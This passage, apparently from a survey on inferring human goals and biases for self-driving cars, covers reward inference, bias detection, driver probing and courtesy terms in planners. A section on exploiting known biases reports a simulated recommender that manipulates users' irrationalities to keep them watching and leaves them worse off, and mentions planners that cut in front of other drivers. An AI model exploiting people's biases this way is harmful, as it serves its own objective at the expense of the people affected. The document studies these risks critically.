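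Some driving tasks have known goals. Eriksson and colleagues told their drivers to gain exactly three minutes, so a miss counted as an error. An engineer who learns from such a task assumes that the drivers adopted this goal and weren't also trying to have a comfortable ride. The engineer also assumes that drivers will make the same error when they choose their own goals. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks. An engineer who assumes near-optimality makes a more openly normative judgement that a driver's usual behaviour is nearly right. This assumption is least reliable for a driver with a strong bias.

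### Examples labelled with rewards

Learning the decision procedure may be unnecessary. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to infer goals directly from behaviour. The training data combine recordings of behaviour in many tasks with states that have known rewards. One part of the network summarises the recordings from a task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state.

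On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, this method came close to the maximum score for all 12 kinds of people. It also worked on much odder behaviour by simulated robot arms. In one test, the recorded arm only reached towards where an object should go and never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitate the recorded behaviour scored 0 or less.

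Consistent errors did less harm than noise. If the arm always reaches for the mirror image of its target, the network can learn to reverse the error, whereas random movements destroy information about the target. Similarly, a car could learn where a driver wants to stop if she always stops a metre too far.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited training data, the inferred rewards converge to the average of all possible reward functions, weighted by how probable each one is given the behaviour. The proof assumes that the network can represent this average, that training finds the best fit, and that new people behave like those in the training data. The average is the best available guess, but it can mix up error and preference. Suppose 70% of the drivers in the training data who stop at certain yellow lights dislike running red lights, and the other 30% overestimate the risk.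 For a new driver who stops at the same lights, the network will infer a 70:30 average of the two reward functions, however much data it was trained on.

In the robot tests, a simulator supplied the labels for 1,280 tasks, with 10,000 labelled states each. With only 80 tasks and 100 states each, the score on the harder of two tasks fell from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot could go, the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks that the robot could exploit. A simulator can't supply a real driver's rewards. Engineers would have to get them from the driver's own ratings or from a rule such as "smooth braking is good", and whoever supplies the labels decides which habits count as errors.

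### Planned failures

*From Observation to Intervention* proves theorems about a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. A commuter who picks a route each morning faces a similar choice, if arriving on time counts as a success. The person in the model has an uncertain estimate of each option's chances and uses Thompson sampling, randomly drawing a plausible value for each option and choosing the option with the highest value.

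One theorem covers a fixed perceptual bias. Whatever the person believed beforehand, they perceive a real success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that truly succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a commuter remembers every punctual trip correctly but counts 20% of late arrivals as punctual. A route that is on time 50% of the time will seem to be on time 60% of the time. An accurate commuter whose route really is on time 60% of the time will form the same impressions. If the two start with the same beliefs and use the same rule to choose routes, any given sequence of choices is as likely from one as from the other. Someone who sees only their choices can only guess which of them is biased.

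This result is less worrying for a car that records when its owner arrives. In simulations, an observer who also saw the outcomes gradually learned whether the person was biased. The car would still need to know what its owner considers late.

The other theorem concerns confirmation bias, which depends on what the person already believes. Someone with this bias perceives every success correctly but tends to mistake the failures of a trusted option for successes. If m is the chance of success they expect, they recognise a failure with probability at most

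C(1 − m)^p

where C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, someone who expects an option to succeed 90% of the time recognises at most 1% of its failures. Under certain conditions on their initial beliefs, such a person has some chance of staying with an inferior option forever.

To expose the bias, the observer makes the person choose one option many times in a row and ensures that it fails every time. An unbiased person loses confidence in the option, while a biased one probably gains it. By the theorem, after enough failures, the person's next choice shows whether they are biased, with any chosen reliability. The theorem assumes that both types start with the same beliefs and that the biased one trusts the option enough to overlook every failure with high probability. For 90% reliability with C = 1 and p = 2, a commuter would trust the option enough if her confidence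 matched a record of about 60 on-time trips and one late one.

In simulations, 16 forced failures separated biased from unbiased people almost completely, although the theorem guaranteed success only after 260. In a gentler version, the person is never forced to choose the option, and it fails only when they pick it. This version took 27 rounds, but an unbiased person experienced about 10 failures instead of 16. The biased person in this comparison was an extreme case who initially recognised only about one failure in 3,600. The test also detected weaker biases, but not the weakest.

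This test cannot detect some biases. If people miss some successes but never mistake a failure for a success (v = 0), forced failures don't help, because biased and unbiased people perceive them identically. If people sometimes do mistake a failure for a success, forced failures can lead biased and unbiased people to choose differently, but nobody has yet proved how well this identifies the bias. Whether confirmation bias could be detected from choices alone is also an open question.

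A navigation system that used the test would have to make its owner late 16 times or fabricate traffic reports. *From Observation to Intervention* calls even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use and recommends a strict ban on fabricated outcomes.

A more basic limit is that everyone in the model wants successes, and the observer knows what counts as one. A commuter who keeps taking the coastal road after 16 late arrivals would look biased, but she may enjoy the view and not mind being late. The test can therefore identify an error only after someone has decided what the person wants.

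### Nudging another driver

A self-driving car can intervene more gently by making a small move and observing how another driver reacts. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a motion planner that does this to find out whether a driver is attentive or distracted. The planner starts with a probability for each state and updates both after each reaction, assuming that drivers are noisily rational and that attentive and distracted drivers have different reward functions. It favours manoeuvres that are expected to reduce its uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is highest when both states are equally likely.

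Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted, which is one bit of uncertainty. If attentive drivers brake for a nudge 90% of the time and distracted ones 20% of the time, observing the driver's response to a nudge removes about 0.4 bits on average. If the car stays in its lane, attentive drivers might brake 10% of the time and distracted ones 5%, so observing whether the driver brakes removes less than 0.01 bits on average.

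In simulations, the car nudged into a neighbouring lane, braked in front of a following driver, or crept into an intersection. It estimated the driver's state more accurately than a car that only observed, which sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive. Sadigh and colleagues also found a significant advantage for the active car with human participants, some of whom they distracted with phones.

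Their model of distraction treats an error as a preference. They represented a distracted driver by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions in the reward function, so this driver sees the other car but cares less about hitting it. That may be good enough for predicting the next few seconds, since an inattentive driver and a reckless one will both keep going. But sounding the car's horn might make the inattentive driver brake, while it would do little to change the reckless one's mind. A nudge can reveal who yields, but the engineers' choice of model determines whether a failure to yield counts as inattention or indifference.

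Probing also creates danger. In the example, the car learns most when the driver doesn't brake, but it is then closer to someone who may not be looking. For safety, Sadigh and colleagues made the car weigh information against its ordinary goals, such as avoiding collisions, and they set the balance by experiment. Probing also inconveniences attentive drivers, who brake for a car that didn't need the space, and the drivers behind them may have to brake too. The researchers say further work is needed on whether people will accept such probing. Their model also assumes that the driver's state stays the same throughout the encounter, although a nudge may make a distracted driver look up.

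### Comparing what drivers do with what they say

A car can also ask its owner for her opinion. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, as choices from different sets. In a comparison, the owner chooses between two recorded trips. In a demonstration, she chooses from all the ways she could have driven. Noisy rationality can describe both, but answering a question may be much easier than driving well, so the two may need different values of β.

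In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave each person four known goals, collected five responses for each, and found the β that made those responses most likely. They then used that β to infer an unknown goal from five more responses. For noisy simulated people in a grid world, this worked significantly better than the common default of β = 1 and about as well as knowing the true β. They report that fitting β also helped when people had systematic biases, in simulation and in a study with real participants.

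Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If someone makes a choice worth 2 units less than the best one, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−2β). This is 14% for β = 1 but less than 1 in 20,000 for β = 5, so a car that assumes β = 5 may almost rule out the owner's true goals after a single slip. Villin and colleagues proved that a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, but their result concerns a person's whole policy. Ghosal and colleagues' algorithm had only five responses and was limited to a fixed list of 1,000 possible reward functions, so it couldn't rescale the rewards freely.

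Fitting β doesn't correct a bias. If a driver stops at 70% of yellow lights where going is better, the best-fitting β is 0, and the car learns nothing from those stops. But ignoring them is safer than treating them as reliable evidence of what she wants.

When β was low, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even when β was the same for both. A likely reason is that a comparison reflects the total difference between two whole trips. If one trip is 5 units better than another, someone with β = 0.3 will choose it 82% of the time. If one steering action is half a unit better than another, the same person will choose it only 54% of the time.

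The fitted values of β matter most when an owner's driving and her answers disagree. Suppose she leaves a short gap on ten drives but chooses the longer gap in three comparisons, and the gap she prefers is worth 1 unit more to her. If the car assumes β = 1 for both kinds of feedback, it will calculate odds of about 1,100 to 1 that she prefers the short gap. If calibration gives β = 0.5 for driving and β = 2 for comparisons, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of the long gap. Both calculations treat the ten drives as independent evidence, although they may be one habit repeated ten times.

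Basu and colleagues found a similar disagreement among their students, who tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. People may reasonably want more space when they aren't in control, so this preference doesn't have to mean that the students drove badly or answered wrongly. An owner might also give the answer that sounds responsible. Calibration measures how reliably she pursues an assigned goal, not whether she is sincere about her own. An engineer who trusts her answers over her driving is therefore making a normative assumption.

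### Choices made with accurate information

Economists have a similar problem when they use people's choices to judge what makes them better off. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying on choices except those made under a demonstrable misperception. In one of their examples, an American visitor to Britain looks left before stepping into the road and is hit by a car coming from the right. Looking the wrong way is evidence that the visitor made a mistake rather than wanted to be hit, and an observer can establish which way the visitor looked without a theory of what pedestrians ought to want.

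In this approach, one option counts as better for someone than a second if, in the remaining choices, they never pick the second when both are available. If the remaining choices conflict, the approach doesn't rank the two options.

The pace display could help a driver make better-informed choices. Suppose the driver who chose 130 km/h thinking it saved two minutes sees that it saves only 50 seconds. If she slows down to 110, the car should disregard her first choice and act on the second. If she continues at 130, her mistake about the minutes probably wasn't the reason for her speed, and the car has better evidence that she is in a hurry or likes driving fast.

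Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices between bets can reveal mistaken beliefs. An observer could offer the driver at the yellow light a choice between $10 if the light turns red before she gets through and $10 if she wins on a wheel with known odds. Since the prize is the same, if she cares only about the money, she will pick the bet she thinks she is more likely to win. If she switches to the wheel once its chance of winning exceeds 10%, she believes the light has a 10% chance of turning red. If the true chance is 5%, she is mistaken, however much she dislikes running red lights. A driver who knows that the chance is 5% but overweights it would switch at 5%, so the bet can also distinguish holding a false belief from overweighting a correct one.

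Someone still has to decide what counts as a misperception. Physics determines how many minutes a speed saves, but not whether a driver who overweights a known 5% risk is mistaken or just cautious. It also doesn't determine whether she judges danger better before or after watching a video of a crash. Even two accurate displays can lead to different choices. For example, she may dismiss a saving of fifty seconds a trip but care about the same saving shown as more than six hours a year, over 450 trips. A road-safety agency and a driver might disagree about which figure she should see when she makes the choice that is taken as her preference.

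A defender of the approach can reply that it requires evidence of a misperception, such as eye movements or a wrong estimate of the time involved, so an official can't dismiss a driver's choice just because the official would have chosen differently. This requirement protects the driver in clear cases, but somebody has to judge the unclear ones.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, automated a similar filter for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains language models on people's preferences between answers. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced a given preference, and the algorithm sets

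β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a preference with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02, so the second has almost no influence. Models trained this way favoured biased answers less often, even when most of the preferences in the training data were biased. But Horter and colleagues simulated those preferences using test questions that had a correct or least biased option, and there is no such known answer for how closely a driver should follow the car in front.

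### Drivers who are still learning

Practice removes some errors, so a car that watches a driver for long enough may be able to infer what she wants from how she ends up driving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives guarantees for two kinds of learner. If the driver has no regret, the car can find her preferred actions by assuming that she prefers whatever she did last time in the same situation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this rule is at most the limit on her own loss plus 1 for each distinct situation.

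If she is noisily rational and her estimates of the rewards converge to the true ones, her less frequent choices also show how strong her preferences are, which the no-regret assumption alone can't reveal. The car counts how often she takes each action and reverses the noisy-rationality formula. For a yellow light, this gives

difference in reward = ln(share of stops / share of goes) / β

Suppose a new driver with β = 1 stops at half of her first 50 yellow lights and at 73% from then on. The 73% rate corresponds to a true difference of 1 unit. The car's estimate of the difference is 0.47 units after 100 lights and 0.94 after 1,000. The guarantee is weaker for actions she rarely takes, and it holds only if β is known.

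Both guarantees treat an experienced driver's behaviour as the standard for what she wants. This is reasonable for errors that experience corrects, such as misjudging the width of a new car, but less so when experience gives no clear feedback. A driver who overestimates the time she saves at 130 km/h never finds out when she would have arrived if she had driven at 110. A commuter with confirmation bias may never leave an inferior route, in which case her average loss doesn't disappear and the no-regret assumption is false. In both cases, a longer record of consistent driving would only strengthen the car's inference that the error is a preference.

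## How the car should act while the question is open

A self-driving car has to act before it can determine why another driver did something odd. The reason often doesn't matter for prediction, because explanations that produce the same policy also produce the same forecast. It matters more when the car acts on a driver's behalf and has to copy or correct the odd behaviour.

### Forecasts without goals

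Many prediction systems never infer a goal. According to Rahmani and colleagues, engineers now widely use imitation learning and reinforcement learning in traffic simulation, and increasingly in self-driving cars on real roads. In the simplest kind of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, a neural network predicts what a driver will do in each recorded situation, and training reduces the average prediction error. The network has no separate parts for what drivers want and how they go wrong, so it learns a habitual mistake the same way it learns a preference.

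How engineers measure a network's prediction error can matter more here than why drivers behave as they do. Suppose half of all drivers brake at 3 m/s² for a merging car and the other half don't brake. A network that minimises squared error will predict braking at 1.5 m/s², which nobody does. A network that gives probabilities for a list of actions can correctly assign 50% to each.

Such a predictor can fail when conditions change, and the self-driving car may itself change them. Recordings of human traffic show people reacting to other people. If the car merges into gaps that human drivers leave alone, drivers who braked out of courtesy may stop doing so, while those who braked because they misjudged closing speeds may brake harder. The recordings don't show which drivers braked for which reason. Rahmani and colleagues note that models of a single vehicle treat everyone else as part of the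 surroundings, which may not fully capture such interactions.

### Lowering confidence after a surprise

When a driver does something unexpected, the car can trust its forecast less. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, keep the noisy-rationality formula but interpret β differently. They treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains the person, and call it model confidence. After each action, the robot updates the probability of every candidate value:

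new P(β) ∝ P(action | β) × old P(β)

About ten candidate values are enough. The robot also gives older observations less weight, because a model that has just failed may soon work again.

Suppose a driver approaching a yellow light can either ease off or press on in each short interval, and easing off is worth 1 unit more in the car's model. The car starts with two equally likely values of β, 0 and 6. The driver presses on half the time if β = 0 but only 0.25% of the time if β = 6, so the car forecasts a 25% chance of pressing on. If the driver presses on, β = 0 becomes about 200 times as likely as β = 6, and the forecast for the next interval rises to almost 50%. The car makes the same adjustment whether the driver's foot slipped or the driver is rushing to a hospital that the model doesn't include.

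The adjustment makes the car more cautious. With the payoffs from the earlier left-turn example, it should turn only if the driver has less than a 1 in 101 chance of pressing on in the next interval. From its starting point, the car needs to see the driver ease off seven times in a row before it turns. After one surprise, it needs 14 (ignoring the lower weight of older observations), and by then the gap may have closed.

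Because of the 50% limit, lowering β also can't make the forecast accurate for a driver who presses on every time. A car that had learned the driver's bias could predict this behaviour and plan around it, while a car that only lowers β has to prepare for both possibilities.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people. They replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same room, and compared updating β with fixing it at a low value (0.05) or a high one (10). When people walked straight to a goal included in the quadcopter's model, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the model, the version that updated β generally kept further from them than the other two did and arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown destination, the distances were similar, but the updating version was several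 seconds faster.

The updated version was therefore less cautious overall than one that always distrusts its model. But the quadcopter flew at no more than 0.25 m/s in each direction, and the recorded walkers couldn't react to it. A car in traffic moves much faster and often has impatient drivers behind it, so unnecessary caution may do more harm.

A later version also updates the probabilities of different goals. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, say that robots using earlier versions had to move slowly because the predictions took too long. Their program draws many combinations of goal and β, simulates a possible path for each on a graphics processor, and produces 125 forecasts a second. If a shopper turns from the milk towards the bread, the robot can now infer a new goal and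 stay confident instead of treating the turn as erratic. If the shopper heads for something that isn't on the robot's list of goals, the robot still treats the movement as erratic and lowers β.

Engineers must also choose how much risk to accept. Fisac and colleagues allowed a 1% chance of collision, while one of the planners that Lu and colleagues describe heavily penalises a path only when the chance reaches 10%. Given the same forecast, one robot may therefore stop while another keeps going.

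### A risk tolerance for each driver

Instead of trusting its model less, a car can fit the model to the driver. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, estimate each driver's tolerance for risk. Their program watches a driver for five seconds and calculates an aggressiveness score from behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and weaving between lanes. A linear formula converts the score into a risk parameter θ, which is negative for drivers who seek risk and positive for those who avoid it. The planner then assumes that the driver minimises

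perceived cost = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θ × cost)]

where E denotes the average over possible outcomes. Suppose a merge has an even chance of costing a driver 0 or 10 units. Someone neutral about risk treats it as a cost of 5. With θ = 0.2 it seems to cost 7.2, and with θ = −0.2 only 2.8, so the second driver will attempt merges that the first avoids. The planner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver can do better by changing only their own.

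In simulated merges, cautious vehicles generally yielded to aggressive ones and kept further away from them. When 27 people watched two of the planner's trajectories, 26 correctly picked the aggressive one. The planner can therefore produce driving that people recognise as aggressive or cautious, but this doesn't show that it correctly estimates a real driver's attitude to risk.

Chandra and colleagues also report that when a planner assumes every driver is neutral about risk, the error in the smallest distance between two simulated vehicles is up to 10%, or 4.25 centimetres. If the driver is actually aggressive, the car comes closer than it should, and if the driver is actually cautious, both may briefly wait for the other to go. The researchers conclude that modelling drivers makes navigation safer, but they didn't measure crashes. Their simulation was also open-loop, and they computed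 the driver's score and the final trajectories in two separate programs.

Whether θ measures a preference doesn't matter much for prediction. A driver who overtakes because they enjoy risk and one who overtakes because they overestimate the time it saves may get the same value of θ, and the car should keep its distance from both. But if one of them were the car's passenger, the car would need to know whether that person enjoys risk or overestimates the time saved.

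### Correcting a driver or respecting a choice

Suppose a driver is approaching a stationary queue at 108 km/h and hasn't braked yet. Stopping takes 150 metres at a gentle 3 m/s², 90 metres at 5 m/s² and 64 metres at 7 m/s², which is about as hard as many cars can brake on a dry road. A driver who likes to brake firmly may do nothing until the queue is 90 metres away, and until then the car can't tell them from a driver who hasn't seen it. After that, its assistance system has 26 metres, or 0.9 seconds, before even hard braking is too late.

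*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a driver model for a similar emergency, in which a partly automated car hands control back to its driver. In a driving simulator, 41 people each took control 32 times as the car approached roadworks at 100 km/h. In most trials, they had been watching a video, playing a phone game or reading.

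The model represents errors in judging distance, the delay before an action takes effect, and "looming aversion" (how strongly a driver reacts to something approaching quickly). The program simulates the previous half second with 20 different settings of these parameters and gives more weight to the settings that best match what the driver did. It then uses the weighted settings to predict the next three seconds.

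The researchers tested the model on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision. It predicted the collision at least half a second ahead in 89.5% of them, compared with 41.5% for a version without these human limits and 22% for a rule that assumed constant speed and direction. The model predicted the collision at least two seconds ahead in 58.5% of the takeovers, compared with 0% for the version without the limits and 15% for the rule.

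Every test case ended in a collision, so these results don't include a false-alarm rate, and a system that always warned would have scored 100%. Suppose the model also warned in 20% of safe takeovers. About 27% of takeovers in the simulator ended in a collision, so roughly four in ten warnings there would be false. If only one in a thousand takeovers on a real road would end in a collision, there would be more than 200 false alarms for every correct warning.

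The model also assumes that some behaviour is an error. Its reward function penalises every driver for exceeding 100 km/h, so it can't represent someone who likes to drive faster. It can only describe such a driver as having poor perception, slow reactions or little looming aversion. Sun and colleagues call looming aversion a bias, but it is a penalty in the reward function for closing in quickly, so a low value could also describe a driver who is comfortable braking late.

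Eye tracking provides some independent support for the model's inferences. On average, more than three quarters of the periods when the model inferred unusually poor perception overlapped with unusual eye movements. But any overlap counted as a match, and 35% of moments counted as unusual on one eye-movement measure alone, so many matches could have occurred by chance. A comparison with randomly chosen periods would show how many. Even so, a camera can help in clear cases, because a driver who is looking at a phone probably hasn't chosen to brake late.

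Sun and colleagues suggest matching the help to the cause. If the driver's reactions are slow, the car could keep the automation on briefly or prepare the brakes. If the driver is judging distances poorly, it could simplify the display and recommend larger gaps. They haven't tested this help with drivers, and they leave trust and user experience to future work. The Lunar Lander players described earlier felt more in control with assistance, but that system was designed to carry out their intentions. A driver who meant to brake late may not feel the same way when the car brakes early.

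The car may not need to settle the question before acting, because one of the two possible mistakes is usually worse than the other. The table gives made-up figures for the harm to the driver.

| Situation and response | Cost if the driver is mistaken | Cost if the driver chose this |
|---|---|---|
| Late braking: do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Late braking: sound a warning | 20 | 1 |
| Late braking: apply the brakes | 2 | 10 |
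| High speed: do nothing | 4 | 0 |
| High speed: show the minutes saved | 1 | 1 |
| High speed: slow the car down | 0 | 20 |

Let p be the probability that the driver is mistaken. For late braking, the expected loss is 20p + (1 − p) from a warning and 2p + 10(1 − p) from applying the brakes. The car should do nothing if p is below about 1%, apply the brakes if p is above 33%, and sound a warning in between. For high speed, it should do nothing if p is below 25%, slow the car down if p is above 95%, and show the minutes saved in between. If p is 40%, the car should therefore apply the brakes when the driver brakes late, but only show the minutes saved when the driver is going fast.

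The result depends on who sets the values in the table. A road-safety agency might rate the harm of slowing down a driver who likes speed at much less than 20. The table also leaves out other people, who are in the same danger whether the driver chose the speed or misjudged it. An unnecessary warning does more harm if it leads the driver to switch the system off, since the driver then loses the necessary ones too.

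### Taking advantage of a known bias

A system that learns a driver's biases to help the driver can also exploit them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that it is more dangerous for a system to learn people's irrationalities than their preferences. A system that has learned only their irrationalities can achieve its goals without giving them anything of value, while one that has learned only their preferences has to offer them some of what they want in return.

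Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated video recommender whose only aim is to get users to watch each video to the end. The probability that they do is

P(watch) = exp(−x² − y²)

Here x measures how far the video is from the user's preferences, and y measures how far its tricks, such as cliffhangers, are from those that work on this user. The user's benefit from watching is 10 − 100x², so the tricks add nothing to it. A video with x² = 0.05 and y² = 0.5 benefits the user by 5 units and has a 58% chance of being watched to the end. One with x² = 0.2 and y² = 0.1 leaves the user 10 units worse off but has a 74% chance of being finished, so the recommender picks it.

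In the simulation, a recommender that knew both users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of videos, but left them worse off by about 2.4 units on average. One that always chose the best video for the user got them to finish 46%, and they gained about 3 units. A recommender that started out knowing only their preferences did less harm at first, then did more as it learned which tricks worked.

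Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and then working out their values from behaviour. This advice counts against methods that learn a driver's decision procedure first. But the harm in their simulation depends on the recommender's objective, and knowing which tricks work would do no damage if that objective were the user's benefit. Learning values directly also requires normative assumptions.

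A car could use other drivers' biases to gain the right of way. For example, large vehicles seem to arrive sooner than small ones, which is called the size-arrival effect. An automated truck could rely on this effect to make other drivers hold back, and go first where they would have pulled out ahead of a motorcycle.

The distinction between preferences and irrationalities is less reassuring in traffic than in a video app, though. Drivers can't opt out of meeting another car the way a user can close a video they don't like. If a self-driving car pushes in, it can rely on the other driver's sensible wish to avoid a crash. It only needs to predict accurately that the driver will brake, without knowing why or knowing about any bias.

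Some motion planners already produce this behaviour. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that cars that plan around people's reactions have started to cut in front of them and to inch forward at intersections to go first. A car can do this without being programmed to be rude if its reward function includes only its own safety and progress, because taking another driver's space doesn't lower its reward as long as that driver brakes.

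### Counting the other driver's inconvenience

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues add a courtesy term to the car's objective:

total cost = own cost + courtesy weight × max(0, driver's cost − driver's reference cost)

The reference cost is what the other driver would have incurred in some fairer situation. Suppose turning left immediately costs the car 1 unit and waiting costs it 4. An oncoming driver's cost is 6 if the car turns and 2 if it waits, and the reference cost is also 2. Without courtesy, the car turns. With a courtesy weight of 1, the car adds the driver's cost above the reference to its own, so turning costs 1 + 4 = 5 and waiting still costs 4. The car therefore waits, as it does for any weight above 0.75.

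In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a courteous car let an oncoming driver pass before turning left, while a selfish one turned immediately and made the driver brake. When changing lanes, the courteous car left a larger gap or merged behind the other driver. They also report that adding courtesy to a model brought its trajectories significantly closer to those of real drivers in the NGSIM recordings.

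Whether a courteous car yields depends on the baseline it uses to measure the inconvenience it causes other drivers. Sun and colleagues consider a driver who wants to turn right in front of an approaching self-driving car. If the baseline is a road without the car, or a car that does everything it can to help, a courteous car slows down and lets the driver go first. If the baseline is a car that keeps doing what it was already doing, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car can go first without adding inconvenience. This last baseline accounts for the needs of the car's own passengers, but it may also reward a car that speeds up early to strengthen its claim to go first.

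The car gets a penalty for making the other driver worse off than the reference, but no credit for making them better off. Sun and colleagues base this on people's loss aversion. Their model otherwise assumes that the other driver responds optimally. A real driver may brake later than predicted, so the larger gaps a courteous car leaves also give some protection if the driver model is wrong.

The car can only judge how much it inconveniences another driver by the goals it attributes to her, so mistaking an error for a preference can also make it misjudge what is courteous. Suppose a driver wants a gap of four seconds but perceives gaps as 25% longer than they are. She accepts gaps of 3.2 seconds, and a car that assumes she perceives them accurately will infer that she wants only 3.2 seconds. It may then leave her that gap and calculate that it hasn't inconvenienced her. If the car can't tell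 whether she misjudges gaps or likes short ones, it can leave her four seconds, which delays it by less than a second.
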